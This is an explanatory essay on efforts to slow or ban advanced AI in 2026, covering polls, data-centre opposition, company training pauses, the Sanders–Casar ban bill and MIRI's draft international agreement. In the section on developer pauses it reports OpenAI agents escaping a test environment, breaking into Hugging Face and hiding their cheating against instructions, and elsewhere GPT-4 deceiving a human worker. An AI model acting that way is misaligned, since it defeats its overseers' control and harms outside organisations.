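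People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want it to stop. In the same week, Quinnipiac University in Connecticut polled 1,202 adults (최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*) and asked which of four options came closest to what they thought American AI companies should do. 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another 14% chose the current pace, and 5% chose going faster (El Balad, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*).

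Even the strictest option is a pause until someone has checked the systems. A poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

El Balad also reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents considered it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI. Since 77% wanted to stop or slow down, at least 46% (77 + 69 − 100) must have held both views. They could get both if China slowed down too, but not if only American companies refused to continue.

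Few people seem to object to AI on principle. In a survey published in July by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 46.2% rejected the view that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it, given the potential benefits. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is easy to support in a poll, and people who want one may still be happy for companies to build those systems.

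People's behaviour is even further from refusal. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the release for an earlier poll, reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. Some may feel they have no choice. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), fears that driverless trucks will take his job but says he can do nothing to control AI: "It's going to evolve."

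A religious leader might turn such unease into a change in behaviour. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV, who leads about 1.4 billion Catholics, addressed AI in an encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching. Encyclicals have a mixed record of changing what people do. Paul VI condemned artificial contraception in a 1968 encyclical, but most American Catholics of childbearing age used it anyway. To stop AI through conscience, a pope would have to persuade the few thousand people who build frontier models, many of whom are not Catholic.

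### Refusing the data centres

Local opposition to data centres puts more direct pressure on AI companies. In March, 65% of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). The most common reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). By September, opposition had reached 72%, 최 reports. The opposition unites politicians who agree on little else, such as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In November, voters passed most of the restrictive measures on local ballots. Sanders is seeking a national moratorium.

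Without a national rule, nearly every suitable place would have to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that developers could use any of 500 sites, and that each community had a 99% chance of turning them down, independently of the rest. The chance that all 500 refused would be

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%,

and on average five would accept. Real communities influence one another, so a wave of opposition could close many sites at once. But developers can look abroad, and they can offer money to the places that hesitate. Because many residents object to higher bills and heavy water use, a company might win them over by building its own power station and recycling its water. It would have much more trouble with residents who believed that the machines inside might kill them.

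Refusing new data centres also leaves the existing ones running. Local opposition can make AI more expensive and slow the growth of computing power, but would take a very long time to halt AI development.

### Developers who stopped for a while

The companies themselves could refuse, and in 2026 some briefly did. In July more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment, and many broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios reports that they were looking for answers to their assigned task, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the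 answers.

AI agents broke into several organisations that year, including Hugging Face, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. The table is based on the companies' announcements, except for the entry on the shelved model, which the press reported first.

| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
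| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it trusted its new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced at the time |
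| November | Anthropic | The first and largest stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

Some of this restraint was probably expensive. OpenAI gave up the launch of a new flagship model after GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It also postponed plans to sell shares to the public, according to Pointer. These decisions count against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible.

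But neither company gave up building more capable AI. On 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later shelved. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The pauses were also responses to particular failures, and a company that stops to fix a fault has a reason to resume once it thinks the fault is fixed.

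### How long competition lets a company wait

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei said in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but this is a statement of intent, and outsiders have no rule they could use to hold the company to it.

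A simple calculation shows how little time a lead buys. If a company is L months ahead and stops completely, and its rivals advance at a fraction s of their earlier speed, they catch up after

L / s months.

A company with a three-month lead over rivals working at full speed would lose half its lead by pausing for six weeks and all of it by pausing for three months. If the rivals slowed to half speed, the company could pause for six months before they caught up. It could pause indefinitely only if they stopped too.

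This is why Amodei asked for coordination in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first part of his essay, proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside the companies, agreeing on a pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Both men said the industry should slow down, but letting evaluators in was the only step they both promised to take.

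Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and now runs AI at Meta, took a similar position in November. He warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or stop. Fithian proposed instead to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China.

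Maas's essay helps to explain why developers find it so hard to stop alone. He identifies features that seem to have helped people abandon technologies in the past:

- development took a long time, the payoff was uncertain, and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way;
- a single institution controlled the technology;
- the public disliked it.

In 2022 he thought these features were absent or weaker for AI. Public dislike has clearly grown since then. But the other two features are still missing, because AI companies earn money from each new model while they work on the next, and several companies are competing.

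### How many people have to refuse

Merkle, who designed the safeguard that Kurzweil favoured, thought relinquishment useless unless it was complete. He said in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* that if it is 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01%, who will be the least responsible people, will develop the technology. Whether that holds for AI depends on what the 0.01% can do. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and everyone except the owners of 0.01% of them refused to train frontier models, the holdouts would have 2,000 chips. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, they would need about 145 days to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. A run a hundred times larger would take them about 40 years.

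So refusal could work for a while, even with a few holdouts. But if the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, after five years the same 2,000 chips could match that larger run in about 15 months. The holdouts could also buy more chips, unless chipmakers refused to sell to them. A single company with a tenth of the world's chips could keep developing more capable AI even if everyone else had stopped.

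Refusal would also have to last. New engineers who have not pledged to refuse graduate every year, and investors can earn more by funding the one company that continues after all its competitors have stopped.

The philosopher Max More, replying to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said that enforcing relinquishment would create a "frightening dystopia". He is right that the whole world won't voluntarily give up a profitable technology. Whether enforcement would be that bad depends on what the authorities would have to monitor. Policing every biology laboratory and home computer would be far more intrusive than policing a few hundred large data centres.

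A majority that wants AI to slow down can elect people who will pass a law forcing unwilling companies to comply. The slowdown then depends on whether the government can enforce the law and whether other countries pass one too, rather than on anyone's reluctance to build.

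## National laws that would ban superintelligence

A law against superintelligence has to define it clearly enough for a company to know whether its next model would be illegal, and for a court to rule on a model that has already been built. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, is an attempt to do this in the United States, where most frontier developers are headquartered.

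### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban would forbid developing or owning superintelligence and, according to HK01, deploying or funding it. It would also cover AI with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as evading shutdown. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three others: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions.

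The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which the House version generally defines as any system that takes at least 10^25 operations to train. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt with extra training) a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Read literally, the rule would also stop a company from retraining a released model to make it safer.

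After the pause, companies would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could inspect models and order companies to modify a dangerous one, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

A company that violated the bill could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. HK01 reports that other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry.

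Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A prosecutor would therefore not have to prove that an executive intended to build superintelligence, and an executive who took proper care but got a surprising result should avoid prison. However, a company that discovers after training that its model falls under the ban has a strong reason to keep quiet, because the agency it ought to tell is the one that enforces the ban.

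### Its chances of becoming law

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committees and were still there in early November. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

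On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda from its first day in control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his in January. President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democratic votes alone are very unlikely to be enough.

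A hostile president could also undermine the law after it passed, because the president appoints the department's secretary. The secretary adjusts the 10^25 threshold every year and could raise it above any planned training run. Refusing to staff the department would prolong the pause, so a hostile president would do better to staff it quickly and have it issue weak rules. Even a supportive president would need time to set up the department. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies, whereas an AI department would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulated.

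### What the definition covers

The sponsors have already changed their definition of superintelligence once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks". Matching human performance is roughly what AGI means, so the summary would have banned AGI as well. It also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. On the same day, Axios notes, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president thought might count as AGI. If he was right, the summary's definition would have covered that model.

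When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release used a narrower definition, covering AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" (reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). A machine that only equalled people would no longer qualify under this part of the definition.

The new wording still doesn't specify which humans the machine has to exceed, or what counts as a domain. Suppose regulators test a model in 20 fields, and it beats the average adult in 17 of them, the average professional in 12 and the best human in 3. Since "most" means at least 11, the model is superintelligent if regulators compare it with average adults or professionals, but not if they compare it with the best humans. The result also depends on how regulators count fields. If they compare the model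 with professionals but treat five of the 12 fields it wins as one, perhaps because all five are branches of mathematics, it wins in 8 fields out of 16. That isn't most, so the same model would be legal.

The definition also covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody can test for that directly, so regulators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or making plans that last for weeks, and experts would disagree about how strong that evidence is.

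The list of precursors may extend the bill to much weaker systems. GPT-4 showed that it could deceive people in a 2023 test, when it told a human worker that it had a visual impairment so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. A ban on every model that can do this would cover most chatbots, which the sponsors surely don't intend, since Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. According to the one-page summary, the department would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", so perhaps a company could keep a model after retraining it. But retraining may only hide a skill, and knowledge of how a virus spreads is useful to vaccine researchers as well as to people making weapons.

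### Capability, compute or purpose

A ban could define the forbidden AI by what it can do, by how much computation goes into making it, or by what its makers are trying to achieve. The table applies a simple version of each definition to three existing models and one imaginary one.

| Model | Capability: exceeds people in most fields | Compute: at least 10^25 operations | Purpose: built to reach superintelligence |
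|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Legal | Banned, at about 2 × 10^25 | Disputable, since OpenAI was aiming at AGI but sold this model as an assistant |
| Evo 2 (2025), a model of DNA | Legal | Legal, at about 2 × 10^24 | Legal |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Disputable | Almost certainly banned | Disputable |
| A future superintelligence that takes 10^24 operations to train | Banned, once somebody tests it | Legal | Banned, if a prosecutor can prove the aim |

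A rule that bans models based on their capabilities comes closest to targeting what people fear, but a company can test a model only after training it, when someone may already have copied the weights. A regulator who reviews a plan before training begins can only predict what the model will be able to do.

Compute is much easier to check beforehand, because a company must work out how many chips it needs. But it is a poor measure of danger. The 10^25 threshold would cover any new model as large as GPT-4, which companies had far surpassed by 2026. It would not cover Evo 2, although researchers have used the Evo family of models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the creation of new viruses with AI as a reason for the bill, but a pause based on compute alone could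 leave out specialised biological models.

The secretary would also have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, the threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 operations after five years. A thousand H100s could do that much training in nine days, so the department would have to supervise many more organisations.

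A rule based on purpose would work best against companies that say they are building superintelligence, but they could easily stop saying so. The word is also weaker evidence of purpose now that Trump calls AI in general "superintelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Proving purpose would take internal documents or testimony from employees.

The Sanders–Casar bill bases its pause on compute and its permanent ban on capability. This division is sensible, because inspectors can use compute to decide where to look, even though it doesn't reveal what a system can do. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would instead have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Any law that defines superintelligence by capability needs such a programme to run the tests.

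### Freezing the data centres

In March 2026, six months before his superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced another bill that does not define intelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop developers from building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones. It covers any site used to build or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also covers any site with a capacity of more than 20 megawatts that either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid.

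An inspector can measure those things without knowing anything about AI. But the physical test also covers some machines that have little to do with superintelligence. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which simulates subjects such as climate and fusion, draws more than 20 megawatts and uses liquid cooling, so on a literal reading the government could not upgrade it. A site just below the limit could hold about 14,000 H100s and perform 10^25 operations in about 20 days. Regulators could stop its construction only by showing that someone would use it for AI at scale.

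The moratorium would also be hard to end. Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that the government approves AI products before release, that workers share in the economic gains, and that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. One of those laws would have to explicitly end the moratorium. A divided Congress could therefore leave it in place for years, whereas the pause in the superintelligence bill would end once a department had finished its work.

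Like the local refusals, the moratorium would leave existing data centres running. The bill would also bar American companies from exporting computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean nearly every country, including allies. This would slow foreign developers, but it would also give them a strong reason to buy chips designed outside the United States.

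### Objections and intermediate proposals

The White House rejects both the ban and the licensing that would follow the pause. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard. He prefers voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes an order he signed in June that lets developers choose whether to show the government their models before releasing them.

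His administration also objects to creating a new regulator. On 1–2 September, all members of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed principles against creating AI-specific agencies and in favour of using existing ones, according to Forkast. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that governments shouldn't "treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". That is reasonable for AI in a medical device or a car, which existing agencies regulate. But it doesn't deal with a general model that causes harm before anyone has put it to a particular use, as happened when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

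Other critics point to the benefits that a ban would delay. Tom's Hardware reports that a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked Ansari to reconsider in a reply to her post, because AI research might save his life. Casar says he is also excited about possible medical breakthroughs, and the compute threshold would not cover many specialised medical models. But if a treatment for the man's cancer depended on a more capable general model, even a short pause could delay it until after his death.

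The sponsors reply that the companies once promised to stop. Sanders's office quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop development they could not make safe, and cites a pledge to pause that Anthropic has since dropped. Each promise left the company to judge its own safety, and Casar says that relying on a company's own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". Some AI company employees agree with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path.

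The law that Amodei outlined in his November essay, with licensing and waiting periods, falls between the ban and the voluntary approach. How much a waiting period slows development depends on which step it delays. Suppose a company takes six months to produce each generation of models. If it has to wait two months before starting on the next, it will produce six generations in four years instead of eight. If the wait only delays release, the company can train the next model in the meantime and may lose no time, though outsiders get two more months to look for faults.

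TechRadar reports that OpenAI has described limits on intelligence that would rise as safety techniques improve. The Sanders–Casar bill is somewhat similar, because it would license advanced AI once its pause ended. The main difference is that the bill's ceiling is permanent. A rising limit makes more sense for someone who thinks superintelligence can eventually be made safe. The danger is that the companies with the most to gain from raising the limit would also supply much of the evidence that raising it was safe.

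Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praises the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wants "a more measured approach". He has called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president.

### What a ban in one country buys

A national ban, even if perfectly enforced, doesn't apply abroad. ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, is working with legislators in several countries to introduce bans, and the British bill of September 2026 is one result. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill's sponsor argued that a superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". But a machine in another country could attack British power stations over the internet just as well. Google DeepMind is based in London, so the law would affect at least one leading developer, though Google could move the work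 to California.

An American ban would matter far more, because it would stop most of the companies at the frontier. Casar says some people in the industry oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls in the meantime. In an interview transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compares this to American diplomacy in the Cold War. The comparison is imperfect, since the main arms treaties of that period limited both superpowers at once, whereas under the bill the United States would stop first and then negotiate.

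How long the United States could spend negotiating depends partly on its lead over China. MIRI has estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models with downloadable weights were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, the country could pause for longer than these figures suggest, which weakens his case against a pause.

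These measurements record how long the followers took to match a published score while the leaders were still advancing. They leave out unreleased models, so the American lead may be larger than measured. The British figure isn't specific to China, since companies elsewhere also publish weights and some Chinese companies keep theirs secret. None of the figures measures how fast a Chinese company would move with nobody ahead of it. Chinese developers have been able to study American papers and train on the answers of American models, and after a ban they would have to do more of the research themselves.

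The time until a rival catches up is also different from the time a ban adds before anyone builds superintelligence. Suppose American companies would have needed T months to build it, Chinese companies are L months behind, and they advance at a fraction s of the earlier American speed. China then gets there after (T + L)/s months, so the American ban delays superintelligence by

(T + L)/s − T months.

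The table assumes, for illustration, that T is 24 months and L is 6.

| Chinese speed, s | Months until superintelligence | Delay from the ban, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 36 |

The ban would delay superintelligence by exactly the present American lead only if China kept up the earlier American pace. If export controls and the loss of American models to learn from halved that pace, the delay would be three years. If American researchers and investors moved to China and its companies went a quarter faster than the Americans had, there would be no delay. A Chinese company that stole the best American weights on the day the ban began would erase the lead, and at full speed it would build superintelligence in the same 24 months the Americans would have needed.

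## An international agreement to halt AI

If the United States and China stopped together, neither could use the other's restraint to get ahead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI set out the most detailed plan for doing this. They want the two countries to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. When they published the plan in November 2025, they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it straight away, but they admitted that the political will did not exist.

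### What the draft would forbid

The draft limits training by compute. Nobody in a member country could use more than 10^24 operations to train a model. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report its code, data and estimated compute, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run. Smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI's *Summary* adds that nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to further train a finished model. People could keep using existing models.

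The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and many existing models exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because they expect better algorithms by the time any agreement takes effect.

Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. That is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, and it cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would reach the banned level after

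10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. They would pass 10^22 in only 18 days, so a small laboratory could break the reporting rule without anyone noticing, but it would have trouble breaking the ban.

This margin would disappear if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, faster than the halving used for illustration so far. In one year, 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations. After five years of progress at that rate, those operations would achieve as much as about 5 × 10^25 do today, more than twice the number used to train GPT-4. A single idea can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2.

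The draft therefore restricts research as well. Members would ban or supervise work on better training methods for general AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many sites. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would stay legal. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, since progress in either chips or algorithms could make up for a freeze in the other. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

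The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that decides unanimously and can admit other members. Beneath it, a technical body would track chips, inspect sites and update the thresholds. Its director could change a key threshold in an emergency, but the change would last only 30 days without the Council's approval. Members would first respond to a violation with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could disrupt the project with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, military force.

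The halt has no set end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it.

### Two shorter proposals

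Two years earlier, while working at the London AI company Conjecture, Miotti drafted a treaty with the same upper limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is a one-sentence call for a prohibition until two conditions are met.

| | Draft agreement (2025) | Compute-cap treaty (2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) |
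|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Training above 10^24 operations | Developing, owning or using a system above 10^24 operations, and any AGI or superintelligence | Developing superintelligence |
| Supervised | Training from 10^22 to 10^24 | Systems from 10^21 to 10^24 | Nothing |
| Existing large models | Stay in use | Become illegal | Stay in use |
| Research | Some of it banned | Allowed, but the limit falls as methods improve | Not mentioned |
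| Response to violations | Sanctions, then disruption | Reports to the UN Security Council; states negotiate an enforcement agency later | Not mentioned |
| Ends when | Alignment research has a long record of success, among other conditions | An agency has compelling evidence that it can build AGI and superintelligence safely | There is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

Miotti's treaty would reverse AI progress, because it bans possession and use as well as development. In 2023 that would have meant giving up GPT-4 and a few other models. By 2026 it would mean giving up nearly every leading chatbot, which hundreds of millions of people use, so the MIRI draft would now take less away from the public, although it would restrict researchers more. Miotti's treaty also includes a useful provision for countries to rehearse for emergencies by showing at regular intervals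 that they could stop a training run in progress.

The statement's vagueness helps explain why people from opposite ends of politics signed it. People who agree that nobody should yet build superintelligence may disagree about whether a foreign inspector should read a company's code.

### How far diplomacy has got

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once, and suggests four stages:

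1. The United States and China promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking its own chips.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels, and the two countries notify each other before major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking them.
4. They sign an agreement, and other countries join.

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed on part of the second stage. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Two days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for warning each other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the White House, which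 called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council, which called them an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks may not be about machines smarter than people. Negotiators of a ban on superintelligence would probably first have to agree on what the word means.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due in November. That month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI always under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos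 EUA*, and officials still had to settle how the warning channel would work. The leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a country could follow it and still train the most powerful AI it can.

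Even a warning channel would require two steps, according to Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones are bad enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

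Some people outside the talks, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, Miotti and the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill, want a treaty much sooner. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Whether leaders could come to fear it

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade governments to halt AI development, since they regulate nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at everything.

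Neither leader talks as though he believes this. At the Shenzhen summit Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi speaks more readily about safety, but he also wants AI to spread. He has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia and India, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". A cap that froze the technology would conflict with his policy almost as much as with Trump's.

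Leaders might also support a halt because, as Scher and colleagues point out, it would reduce mass unemployment, misuse by terrorists and the danger of an AI-driven war. These benefits could attract more supporters, but most of these problems have less drastic remedies. Governments can restrict automation to protect jobs, for example, or restrict access to the models to keep them from terrorists. A halt lasting decades makes most sense to someone who thinks that nobody could control advanced AI.

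MIRI replies that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. The AI break-ins of 2026 were a mild version of such an event. The United States and China have since agreed to warn each other about such incidents, but not to limit training. A worse incident might frighten them more, but by then an AI capable of causing it would exist, and people might have copied it.

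### Agreeing without trust

Even leaders who feared AI would need some trust in each other to agree to a halt. In the toy game, with a 10% risk of catastrophe (15% if both states build), a state should halt only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. Scher and colleagues think a 10% risk should be enough for a halt, but on the game's numbers it would lead to one only between governments that could check on each other.

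The draft tries to replace trust with checking. Each country would use its own intelligence services as well as the shared inspectors, so it would never have to rely on a neutral body that it suspected of favouring the other side. Whether inspectors and spies could find a hidden project is a technical question. There are also some political problems that good inspections would not solve:

- **Secrets.** Inspectors would see code and data under supervision. Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information might leak, and that the United States would give up its technological lead.
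- **Vetoes.** As MIRI summarises the draft, the Council approves short-notice inspections and decides unanimously. This seems to let a country block an inspection of its own site. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but it would also give a cheat time to move the evidence.
- **Chip exports.** The coalition would restrict exports of chips to outsiders, while the United States already restricts exports of its best ones to China. China would probably demand an end to those controls before joining. Washington would then have to accept more Chinese computing power in return for being allowed to watch it.

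A member could also leave openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the coalition may ensure that the departing country does not keep the means to build superintelligence, and the country must cooperate. But a government leaving to build superintelligence would not want to hand over its chips, and nobody could easily force a great power to do so.

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids. If a country had a million H100-equivalents in monitored data centres and expelled the inspectors, it could perform 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit, in about 29 days. That might not be enough computation to build a superintelligence, particularly if the research ban had stopped methods from improving, but other countries would have little time to react. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips and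 the factories that make them, which could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but rejected this because people would lose the AI they already use. Keeping the chips is probably the most consequential choice in the draft, since it makes the agreement much easier both to accept and to abandon.

### Countries that refuse to sign

Scher and colleagues think a halt has to cover every country, including any that don't join the agreement. They estimate that if the United States and China stopped and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next closest developer would catch up with today's frontier in a couple of years. For a longer halt, the participating countries would have to bring that developer into the agreement or restrain it.

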